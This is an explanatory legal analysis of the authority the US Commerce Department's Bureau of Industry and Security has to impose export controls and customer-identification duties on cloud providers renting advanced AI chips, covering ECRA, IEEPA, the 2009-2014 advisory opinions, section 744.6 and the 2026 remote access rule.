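# Legal authority for imposing export controls and customer-identification duties on US and foreign cloud providers

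## Cloud computing, the Commerce Department and the sources of its power

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power over a network. A company that needs a thousand processors for a month can rent them from a provider instead of buying, housing and running them itself, and it can use them from another continent. US export control law, which restricts what goes to foreign countries, developed around goods carried by ship and aircraft, and it fits cloud computing poorly.

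In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started restricting sales of the most powerful computer chips to China, largely because of their use in artificial intelligence. But the rules generally did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips remotely, in the United States or in any country to which the chips could go without a license (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). BIS now wants to know who rents American computing power and to deny it to some customers. How far it may do so depends on several statutes, orders and regulations that Congress and successive presidents made for other purposes.

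### What a cloud provider sells

The part of the industry at issue is Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), which provides processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs its own software. In Software as a Service, by contrast, the customer uses a finished application such as an email program. An IaaS provider may know little about what a customer is running, which could be an online shop, an attack on a power grid or the training of a large AI model. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) gave the last two uses as reasons for regulating US providers.

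Several companies often supply a single cloud service. In a hypothetical but ordinary arrangement, an AI developer in Shanghai rents chips through a reseller in Singapore, which buys capacity in bulk from a cloud company incorporated in Delaware. An Irish leasing firm owns the chips, which sit in a building in Malaysia that a Malaysian company owns and operates. Of the four suppliers, probably only the reseller has met the customer. The cloud company can see the traffic but perhaps not the customer's name, and the building's owner may know only how much electricity is used. The effect of a legal duty to check customers therefore depends heavily on which company it binds, and no single US law clearly binds all four.

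Know your customer (KYC) duties require a business to establish and verify who its customers are, as banks have long had to do. BIS can impose these duties only under a legal instrument that allows it to. In the 2024 proposal, the duties took the form of a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written program that US providers and their foreign resellers would have to maintain.

### From statute to license condition

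A US agency has only the powers that Congress grants by statute. The two main statutes here are the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign-linked transactions after declaring a national emergency. Both give their central power to the President, who can delegate it to the Secretary of Commerce by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. The President can use an executive order to exercise a statutory power but not to expand it.

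The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes regulations that bind companies directly, including its export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The legal basis for the EAR has built up over decades. BIS maintained them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) until the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) passed in August 2018. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a January 2025 regulation on worldwide chip exports that the agency never enforced, reprints the list of legal authorities for one part of the EAR. The list cites ECRA, IEEPA, an older export statute, five executive orders and a presidential notice.

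A regulation may use less power than the statute provides. *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers their scope, states that it describes how far the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has exercised its authority, not the limits of that authority. This matters for cloud computing because people in the debate confuse the claim that the EAR do not cover an activity with the claim that BIS has no power to cover it.

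Rulemaking under the two statutes has also moved at very different speeds. Executive Order 13984, which rests on IEEPA, directed the Secretary of Commerce in January 2021 to propose KYC rules for IaaS providers. The department asked for preliminary comments that September and published a proposal, which is not binding, in January 2024. By contrast, BIS filed the remote access rule, a chip regulation issued under the EAR, for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies at once and the public comments afterwards.

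Part of the difference is legal. Executive Order 13984 calls for proposed rules, whereas ECRA lets BIS skip the usual notice and comment, so the agency can impose and remove rules quickly. BIS cited that allowance in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which concerns a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. It issued that rule in September 2025, suspended it for a year in November 2025, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

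In guidance, which ranks below regulations, an agency explains how it interprets existing rules. For example, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) "clarified" that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China even if the company's data center is elsewhere, a requirement BIS had introduced in November 2023. Such guidance creates no new duty, but a company that ignores it will have trouble claiming later that it did not know the rule. Advisory opinions, which answer one company's question about one set of facts, are in the same category.

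BIS can also act on companies one at a time. Under part 734, it may inform a particular person that certain foreign-made items fall under its jurisdiction and need a license. If it does so orally, it must follow up in writing within two working days. BIS can also attach conditions to the licenses it grants. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register sets terms for licensing some advanced chips to China, including that the final recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. A foreign company that wants the chips can therefore take on KYC duties even if no general KYC rule covers it.

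Data center operators can also take on such duties voluntarily. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a program, in effect since October 2024, under which BIS approves a data center in advance if it meets physical and cybersecurity standards. US exporters can then ship to it without a separate license for each sale.

### The two sides of BIS

The older side of BIS runs export controls and has two divisions, according to the structure BIS set out in May 2026. Export Administration writes the rules and decides on licenses. When the reviewing agencies disagree about an application, the Operating Committee settles the dispute. Export Administration also includes the office that surveys American companies and is responsible for the health of the US defense industrial base. Export Enforcement's special agents can make arrests, execute search warrants and seize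 goods leaving the country.

The newer side is the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), which deals mainly with foreign technology coming into the United States rather than exports. BIS's *Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS)* describes its mission as investigating whether technology transactions in the United States pose an undue or unacceptable national security risk. It issued its first ban in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. According to Thompson Hine's *Regulations Issued to Redesignate BIS as the Authority Administering Rules*, the Office of the Secretary originally administered the regulations on these transactions, and BIS took them over when OICTS was created on March 15, 2022.

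OICTS rests on executive orders under IEEPA and has no founding statute. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in June 2025, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2025), would give it one. Executive Order 13984 is among the orders that OICTS carries out, so the CIP proposal falls under OICTS even though it concerns foreigners using American services. One bureau has therefore approached cloud companies twice, through separate offices and under separate statutes.

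In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual authorship does not by itself change the rule's legal force, since BIS issued it as an amendment to its own regulations, but it suggests that the views of BIS staff are a poor guide to future policy.

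### The vocabulary of export control

Most of the legal argument turns on a few definitions. In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2020), where ECRA now stands, an "item" is a commodity, software or technology. BIS has jurisdiction over an "item subject to the EAR", and the category is wider than it sounds. It takes in

- everything in the United States, and everything of US origin wherever it is now;
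- foreign-made goods with enough controlled US content, usually more than 25 percent by value, or more than 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed countries;
- some foreign-made goods with no US content at all, if US technology or software, or a plant or essential equipment derived from it, went into making them.

The last of these is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US jurisdiction even if it never enters the United States, regardless of where it was designed or who buys it. An item under US jurisdiction needs a license only if another provision of the EAR requires one, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. A requirement based on what the recipient will do with the item is called an end-use control.

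Three events can trigger a license requirement. An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, with a parallel provision for releases of technology and source code. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country.

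If the chips in the invented example come from Taiwan and fall under the foreign direct product rule, shipping them to Malaysia is a reexport, even if nobody in the transaction thinks of it as American trade. If the leasing firm later sells them to another operator in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. A change in how the chips are used can also count as a transfer, even if they stay in the same rack. BIS relied on this in November 2026.

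Some export controls apply to people rather than goods. For export control purposes, ECRA defines a US person as a citizen or national, a permanent resident or certain other protected individuals, a company organized under US law, or anyone in the United States. The Delaware cloud company is therefore a US person, but on the plain text, a subsidiary it incorporates in Singapore is not, even if wholly owned. Congress could have written a broader definition, as it did in the same statute's part on foreign boycotts, where "United States person" includes foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls in fact.

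### Controlling a chip and controlling time on a chip

The definition of "item" covers commodities, software and technology, but not services. When the Shanghai developer logs in to the Malaysian data center, no chip moves. The developer sends in data and gets results back, but normally receives neither source code nor the know-how to build a processor. It is therefore hard to find an export, a reexport or a transfer in the rental, and for years BIS did not treat it as one. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

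Whether the government controls the item or the service affects whom it can reach. A control on the item follows the chip abroad and through resale, but it is weak within the United States. If a US company sells chips to a data center in Virginia, the sale is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which can occur only within a foreign country. If the data center then rents the chips to the Shanghai developer, there is still no shipment to license. Under these definitions, BIS's item controls reach a data center in Malaysia more effectively than one in Virginia.

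By contrast, a control on the service, such as the rule proposed under IEEPA in 2024, would bind US providers, whatever chips they use, and their foreign resellers. It would have much less effect on a Malaysian company that rents out its own machines with no American firm involved.

Item controls also often depend on what the exporter knows at the time of shipment. A chip seller deals with its buyer once, but a data center can take on a new tenant every week for years after the sale. The EAR treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter cannot just avoid asking, but even a careful exporter cannot know who will rent the machines three years later.

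BIS can get around the gap in two ways without changing the definition of an item. First, it can restrict specific activities of US persons, wherever they are, in support of certain weapons programs and military intelligence, even if no item subject to the EAR is involved. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS warned in 2025 that providing access to advanced chips for AI training could fall under such controls. Second, BIS can regulate the chip because of the service it will be used to provide. The remote access rule does this by requiring a license to send advanced chips to a data center when the sender knows that the center will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, in the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR) or in Macau. The chip is formally still the controlled item, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced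 Semiconductors* (2026) presents this approach as "a logical extension of existing controls."

Not everyone in Congress thought ECRA reached that far. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. The bill would resolve the question by adding remote access to what ECRA lets the government control. McCormick's statement is accurate if he meant a license for the log-in itself, but much less clearly so if he meant a license for the chip that makes the log-in possible. Most of what BIS has done so far falls between licensing the log-in and licensing the chip.

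The main instruments are listed below with their status as of early December 2026, except for the Remote Access Security Act, whose status is as of March.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Persons bound | Duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinions, 2009–2014 | BIS's reading of the EAR | None directly | None; they treat rented computing as outside the EAR | Narrower since the remote access rule |
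| Controls on US persons' activities, with 2025 guidance | ECRA; EAR part 744 | US persons, wherever they are | Get a license before supporting certain weapons or military-intelligence uses | In force |
| Executive Order 13984 and the CIP proposal | IEEPA | US IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Identify and verify customers; keep records | Order signed January 2021; rule proposed January 2024 |
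| Reviews of foreign technology suppliers | IEEPA; Executive Order 13873 | Parties to technology transactions under US jurisdiction | Obey bans or risk-reducing measures | In force |
| License conditions and pre-approved data centers | ECRA; EAR | License holders and chip recipients | KYC, physical security and cybersecurity, as the terms provide | In use |
| Remote access rule (EAR section 744.24) | ECRA | Chip exporters, and owners or operators of data centers abroad | Check customers' ownership; get a license above a set volume of computing | In force since November 19, 2026; comments open to January 19, 2027 |
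| Remote Access Security Act | Would amend ECRA | Whomever later BIS rules name | Licenses for remote access itself | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026; in a Senate committee in March |

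## The advisory opinions that put rented computing outside export controls

On January 13, 2009, BIS wrote a four-page letter to an applicant who had asked how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing. For years, cloud companies could consult it to learn whether export controls covered their business. Two more letters followed, in 2011 and 2014. All three interpret BIS's own regulations and are older than ECRA, so they are poor evidence of what Congress now allows BIS to do.

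### The 2009 letter

The applicant described companies that let customers store data or run set programs on remote machines. The software customers needed to connect was generally open source, and the provider could not see which applications they ran. On those facts, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

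This reasoning holds only if the provider sends the customer nothing else. A provider that sends out software for connecting to the service is exporting that software if it is subject to the EAR. Manuals, instructions and consulting that teach the customer how to use the system can count as technology, unless they are public. Villasenor (2016), in a Brookings Institution paper, observed that the cloud frees users from tracking where data moves, while export rules largely restrict such movements.

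The applicant also asked who the exporter is when data leaves the system. Under the EAR, an exporter had to be in the United States and had to have the power, as a "principal party in interest", to decide whether items go abroad. The principal party in interest is whoever gets the main benefit of the transaction. If a customer in Munich runs a simulation on American machines and downloads the output, the customer gets the main benefit of the export, so the provider is not the exporter unless it is acting as the customer's agent. The customer cannot be the exporter either, because they are not in the United States. BIS therefore identified no exporter in the ordinary case, even though the output might be controlled technology.

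BIS said that a provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service is not subject to the EAR. A US provider does need a license in one case, when it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. For missiles, the provider should consider where the user is, but still need not ask about nationality.

The most interesting answer today is probably the one about License Exception APP, which let exporters ship certain computers without individual licenses. One of its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or over a network. The applicant argued that this condition could not work in a cloud, where software assigns work to whichever machines have free capacity and nobody can tell which customer used which computer. BIS agreed and exempted clouds of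 that kind. But it wrote that the condition would otherwise still apply to a computer exported under APP, even if the owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR.

BIS was already restricting remote access in 2009 as a condition of exporting hardware. It dropped the restriction for clouds because of a practical difficulty, not because it thought it lacked the power. That difficulty is much smaller when an AI developer reserves a particular group of servers for three months, since the provider then knows which machines the developer is using. But the argument that the provider ships nothing applies to reserved servers as well as shared ones.

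### The letters of 2011 and 2014

The second letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" and dates January 11, 2011, dealt with a provider's staff. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Cloud companies employ foreign network administrators, who may be able to see customers' stored technology. BIS concluded that the provider does not make a deemed export in that situation, because it is not the exporter of its customers' data.

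BIS did not say who the exporter was. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) inferred by elimination that it was the customer, and Nixon Peabody (2011), another firm, read both BIS letters as putting the burden of compliance on the cloud user. That makes sense for an engineering company in Ohio that stores controlled drawings with a cloud provider, because the company is in the United States and can be an exporter, but it makes little sense for a customer in Munich. Burns (2011), writing on an export law blog, noted that the problem extends well beyond cloud computing. The servers that route ordinary internet traffic may also have foreign administrators, and some of those servers are abroad even when the sender and recipient are both in the United States.

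The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers online stores whose customers use finished software on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS applied its 2009 reasoning and concluded that the seller exports no software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It added that there may be an export of technology.

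The applicant also asked about a harder case, encryption software that sellers needed a license to export to many foreign governments. BIS wrote that those governments could use the software on a US server without a license. It also said that a seller could export the software to a private company in most countries for use in a cloud storefront, and that government customers could use it there without causing a reexport. A government that needed a license to receive the software could therefore use all of its functions on a server in a neighboring country. Chinese companies later used advanced chips abroad in much the same way.

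Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called BIS's approach literalist. In the blog's example, a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were on a local hard drive. This is a good policy objection, since controls on a program are presumably meant to limit what people can do with it, but it is weaker as a legal argument. The regulations controlled exports of software, and BIS would have had to stretch the word "export" to cover a program that stays where it is.

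Lawyers drew broad conclusions from the three letters. DeButts (2014) wrote that the last one "completes the picture" of how software companies could serve customers abroad from the cloud without needing export authorization.

### What an advisory opinion binds

The 2009 letter ends by warning that obligations may differ if the facts differ in any way from the applicant's, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) gave its clients the same warning. The letter does not cover other agencies' rules, and BIS reminded the applicant that the Treasury Department's sanctions office might require a license for services to certain countries or people.

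The letters do not bind courts or prevent BIS from changing its position. ECRA's transition clause (50 U.S.C. § 4826) keeps earlier rules, orders and "other forms of administrative action" in effect until they are modified or revoked. It is debatable whether an advisory letter counts as an administrative action. If it does, the clause preserves the letter and expressly allows BIS to replace it.

A company that relied on the letters still has some protection for its past conduct. Due process generally requires the government to give fair notice that conduct is illegal before punishing it, and a published letter calling the conduct lawful does nearly the opposite. The defense is stronger the more closely the company's facts match those in the letter. A provider that rented out anonymous shared capacity is in a better position than one that built a cluster for a single Chinese customer and sent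 its own engineers to set it up.

The point became more pressing in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of older AI data centers that companies headquartered in China used remotely. The law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that going forward, the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position without entirely overturning it.

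### What Congress wrote in 2018

Any claim about BIS's power over cloud computing under export control law now has to start from the text of ECRA.

Section 4812(a) of the U.S. Code gives the President two powers. One covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. The other covers the activities of US persons, wherever they are, relating to a specific list:

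- nuclear explosive devices;
- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects;
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

The government can use its power over items to regulate foreigners, but only when an item moves or at least changes use abroad. Its power over activities doesn't depend on an item or a movement, but applies only to US persons and to the subjects on a list. That list covers commercial AI training for a Chinese company only if the training is connected to one of the entries. Congress can expand the list, as it did in December 2022 when it widened the last entry, which had covered only foreign military intelligence services.

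In the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, ECRA defines an export by what the term "includes", a word that usually introduces examples, so there may be other kinds of export. The definitions of "in-country transfer" and "item" use "means" instead, which limits them to what they state. An in-country transfer therefore can't be a change of use outside "the same foreign country".

Section 4813 gives the Secretary of Commerce sixteen implementing powers, four of which could support duties to check customers. Comparing chips shipped to Malaysia with chips already in Virginia shows that these four work very differently depending on whether an export control already applies.

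| Power in section 4813(a) | Chips shipped to Malaysia | Chips already in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Put conditions on licenses (5) | BIS can set terms on who may use the chips | There is no license to put conditions on |
| Require measures for compliance with export controls (7) | BIS can require customer checks that help enforce the license terms | Only the controls on US persons' activities are available to enforce |
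| Require information necessary to carry out the statute (8) | BIS can ask who uses the chips | Arguable, if the information helps to enforce the controls on US persons |
| Take any other necessary action that no other law prohibits (16) | BIS can fill gaps in the licensing system | Weak as the only basis for a duty |

### Does ECRA cover remote access?

One view is that Congress gave BIS no power over remote access as such. The main argument for it is that computing time is not an "item". ECRA's definition of technology covers information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a customer can rent a processor without learning anything about how to make one.

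The rest of section 4813 supports this view. Subsection (d) requires US persons to get a license for activities that may support nuclear devices, missiles and other listed weapons, including "the performance of services" relating to them. Congress knew how to control services, and did so for weapons. If the general power over items already covered services, much of subsection (d) would be unnecessary.

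Supporters of this view also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to ECRA. The bill is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators sometimes propose a bill to settle a doubt or to push an agency that already has the power to act. What some members of Congress thought in 2026 is also little evidence of what an earlier Congress enacted in 2018.

The opposite view is that the letters of 2009 to 2014 were only BIS's interpretation, which it may replace. This is right about the letters, but the statute must also permit the new interpretation, and several of its provisions might allow it.

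One option for BIS is to rely on the open-ended definition of "export" and argue that giving a foreigner the full use of a chip over a network is equivalent to sending the chip. But each example in the definition involves an item leaving the country, or technology or source code reaching a foreign person. In a rental, the foreign customer gets the output of a machine that stays in place. Courts generally read an open-ended list in light of its examples, and rentals would be a large addition to this one.

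Another possible source of authority is section 4812(c), which tells the President to impose controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". That language defeats the argument that a lease or a joint venture differs from a sale, but it does not reach a transaction that involves no "export, reexport, or in-country transfer of items". The statement of policy in section 4811 has a similar phrase about regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons, but it describes the statute's purposes, and the powers are in later sections. The same statement says that the United States should use export controls only to the extent necessary and after considering the effect on the economy, which a cloud company would surely cite in response.

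The remaining possibility is the residual power in section 4813(a)(16) to take any other action "necessary to carry out this subchapter". Any such action must carry out the controls ECRA provides for, which cover items and listed activities, even though the clause sounds much broader in isolation. If the clause could add remote access as a new subject of control, it could add any other subject too, and Congress would have had no reason to write the list in section 4812 or to amend it in 2022.

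The power to require information is a better basis for customer checks, and Congress did not limit it to exporters. Suppose BIS required large US cloud providers to report which customers in China rent more than a certain amount of computing. It could say that it needs the reports to find American companies that are supporting Chinese military intelligence, a purpose clearly within the statute. A narrow reporting rule like this seems defensible. Requiring every provider to verify every foreign customer would be much harder to describe as "necessary" for that purpose. A demand for information also does not in itself let BIS forbid the rental.

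The advisory opinions do not undermine controls on shipping the chip. Because BIS can refuse an export license, it can ordinarily grant one with conditions on how the recipient later uses the chip, including who else may use it. The old condition in License Exception APP was one example. BIS took a related approach in the remote access rule, which controls the chip and does not treat the customer's log-in as an export.

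### Loper Bright and the limits on going to court

Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it early and has held it consistently. Where Congress has left a matter to an agency's discretion, courts must determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency stayed within them.

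The decision helps those who think Congress gave BIS no power over remote access. BIS would have to persuade a judge that its new reading of "export" is the best one, whereas before it could win by showing that the term is ambiguous and its reading reasonable. It would have to do so after publicly holding a different position on cloud computing for well over a decade.

The old letters should not carry too much weight in that argument, however. They interpret the EAR, and courts review an agency's reading of its own regulations under a separate doctrine, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) and did not change in *Loper Bright*. Under *Kisor*, courts defer only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is the agency's official position, so a letter from the head of one division may not qualify. And once BIS amends the regulation, a reading of the old text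 is mostly of historical interest.

*Loper Bright* leaves BIS some room to change course. An agency can still revise its interpretations and use discretion that Congress has delegated to it. Section 4813(a)(16) is a delegation, so a court would probably give BIS some latitude over which measures are necessary to enforce a valid control on chips. But the court would decide for itself whether ECRA covers remote access at all, because that question concerns the limits of the delegation.

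All of this assumes that a court can decide the question, and ECRA makes that difficult. *Loper Bright* rests on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and courts review them. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS's work under ECRA from sections 701 through 706 of that act, with exceptions tied to the penalty provisions. A cloud company therefore cannot bring the usual suit asking a court to set aside an export rule.

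A challenger can still argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but the standard is demanding. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special licenses. The federal appeals court in Washington held that ECRA ruled out ordinary review and that the company would have to show a clear violation of a specific statutory command, which the court thought it was unlikely to do. Under that test, a reading of "export" that is doubtful but not clearly wrong could survive, so the test is, if anything, more deferential to BIS than *Chevron* was.

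A company has a better chance of challenging a rule on remote access if the government prosecutes it for breaking the rule. It can then argue that ECRA never authorized the rule, and the judge has to decide whether the conduct was a crime. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. But few cloud companies would want to risk prosecution to test the law, so a rule with a weak legal basis might govern the industry for years without a court ruling on it.

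### A Chinese customer in Virginia

Suppose a developer in Shanghai rents 5,000 controlled AI chips for three months in a Virginia data center owned by an American company. The developer uploads its data and training code, trains a model, and downloads only the finished model.

Shipping the chips to Virginia does not trigger ECRA, even if they came straight from a factory in Taiwan, because a shipment into the United States is not a reexport. The November 2026 rule refers to data centers "wherever located", but it requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and none of these has occurred in this case.

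Next, the American company gives the developer a log-in. No chip moves, and under the 2009 letter the rental is not subject to the EAR. The chips have a new user, however, and BIS could try to treat that change as an in-country transfer if the chips are in Malaysia, but not if they are in Virginia.

The company has to be careful about what it sends along with the log-in. Open-source tools and public instructions are not a problem, but Wiley's alert notes that BIS's position on hosted software assumed that the foreign user received no code, license key or controlled technology. If the company's engineers show the developer non-public methods for running the cluster, they may be exporting technology, and the company would have to check whether that technology needs a license for China.

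The download is the step that most resembles an export, because a file leaves the United States. Whether it needs a license depends on what is in it. If the developer had used the chips to produce controlled design data for a jet engine, that data could need a license. For the trained model, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category for the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removed that category. Even if the file needed a license, under the reasoning of the 2009 letter neither the developer nor the American company would be the exporter, as long as the company was not the developer's agent.

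As a US person, the American company would still need a license if it knew that the work would support a listed weapons program or Chinese military intelligence, and Treasury sanctions might also prohibit the rental. But if the developer is an ordinary commercial company and not under sanctions, the American company can rent it all 5,000 chips without asking BIS, and the 2009 letter doesn't require it to ask who owns the developer. If it first moved the same servers to Malaysia, the shipment would be an export, and BIS could make the license conditional on who the customers are.

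## The rule on Americans' support for weapons programs and the 2025 guidance on AI training

Section 744.6 of the EAR requires a license for knowingly supporting weapons programs or Chinese military intelligence, and this requirement would apply even to the rental in Virginia. It covers services as well as goods, but only for a few kinds of customer, and it imposes no general duty to identify customers.

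### What section 744.6 prohibits

According to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text of the section as of August 2026, a US person needs a license to "support" any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries;
- missiles, in certain countries including China;
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere;
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on such chemicals;
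- military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

The weapons entries cover work from design to repair, so training a model that helps engineers design a missile could count. The military intelligence entry covers roughly the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces. It probably excludes ordinary army logistics units and civilian spy agencies.

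"Support" includes shipping goods that are outside the EAR, or helping someone else ship them. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the US person knows may assist or benefit a listed end use or end user. Renting out a cluster of chips is both a contract and a service, so BIS already requires licenses for some rentals by US persons. Senator McCormick's statement about BIS's lack of authority is therefore too broad.

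The provider must know about the link to a listed end use, and knowing that the customer is Chinese is not enough. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. Under the 2009 letter, the provider had to know that its service would directly assist the weapons work, but now it only has to know that the service "may" help. Read literally, that could cover almost any computing sold to a large Chinese technology company, since almost any computing may help a missile program. BIS presumably wants something more specific, but the section doesn't say how likely the help must be.

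A provider that needs a license is unlikely to get one. BIS denies applications for support that would make a material contribution to the listed weapons, and it presumes denial for applications to support military intelligence. The section does not apply where another agency already requires a license or prohibits the activity, as the Treasury Department does under some sanctions.

### Licenses that BIS can require by notice

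BIS can also inform US persons that they need a license because an activity "could involve" support for a listed end use. It can notify one company privately or everyone through the Federal Register. A company that receives no notice must still comply with the general prohibitions.

BIS has used public notice to restrict Americans' work for Chinese chip factories. US persons need a license to ship or service equipment that isn't subject to the EAR if they know it will be used to develop or produce chips at certain advanced factories in China. They need the license even if they don't know that any of the chips will end up in a weapon. For some chipmaking machines, they need a license to ship regardless of what the factory makes, but need one for servicing only at advanced factories. BIS imposed these requirements on the basis that the work could support weapons of mass destruction.

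BIS could take the same approach to cloud computing by publishing a notice that renting more than a certain amount of computing to Chinese companies for AI training could involve support for the listed end uses. A US provider would then need a license even if the chips were in the United States and it knew of no weapons project. The August 2026 text contains no such notice. A challenger would argue that ECRA covers only activities "relating to" the listed subjects, and that training a commercial model usually has nothing to do with them. BIS could answer that a chip factory's connection to weapons is just as indirect. Such a notice is probably BIS's best way to require licenses for rentals inside the United States under existing export control law, though the argument for it weakens as the number of ordinary customers it covers grows.

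### The wider statute and the 2024 proposals

BIS added the military intelligence entry in January 2021 through its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). In December 2022, Congress widened ECRA's list to cover foreign military, security and intelligence services generally, which allowed BIS to extend its controls further.

In July 2024, BIS proposed a rule, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), that would have extended section 744.6 to military end users, intelligence end users and military production. It would also have clarified the definition of "support".

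BIS had not put these changes into section 744.6 by August 2026. The section's most recent amendment dated from January 2025, and its last entry still covered only military intelligence. If a US cloud company knowingly trains a supply-planning model for an ordinary Chinese army unit, section 744.6 probably doesn't require a license, although Congress has given BIS the power to require one. Sanctions might still block the deal. BIS could close this gap with a new regulation, without Congress.

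### The May 2025 policy statement on AI training

On May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) issued a two-page policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which it called an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" military intelligence and weapons uses in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It did not withdraw its view that computing capacity is outside the EAR. Instead, it described three situations in which someone may need a license:

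- A supplier ships advanced chips to an IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in those places.
- An IaaS provider that already has the chips changes their end use or end user, knowing that they will be used for such training.
- A US person provides support or performs a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

The situations involving shipments and changes of use apply only if the chips are subject to the EAR, and they can apply to foreign companies. The situation involving services is based on section 744.6 and applies only to US persons, whatever chips they use.

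BIS introduced this list with the condition that there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so the list does not require a license for all AI training for Chinese companies. The most natural reading is that the provider has to know both whom it is training the model for and that the model will be put to a prohibited use. A policy statement could not remove the second requirement, because that requirement is in the regulations.

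Some law firms thought the statement would still make knowledge easier to prove. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argued that the new guidance documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters, which can trigger license requirements for items that would otherwise not need a license. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) expected BIS to bring cases on the theory that a company was aware of a high probability of a prohibited use.

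WilmerHale's argument seems partly right. A provider that has read the statement can't claim that it never thought of military uses. But a potential for military use is much less than a high probability of it, and a finding about AI training in general is weak evidence about any one customer. The statement matters more alongside specific facts, such as a customer advertising its work for a military research institute.

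### How red flags turn into customer checks

On the same day, BIS published a longer document, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists eleven red flags and seven due diligence actions. Most are for chip sellers worried about smuggling. One red flag is a customer with only a residential address who orders more chips than a person could use at home. Another is a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it is buying.

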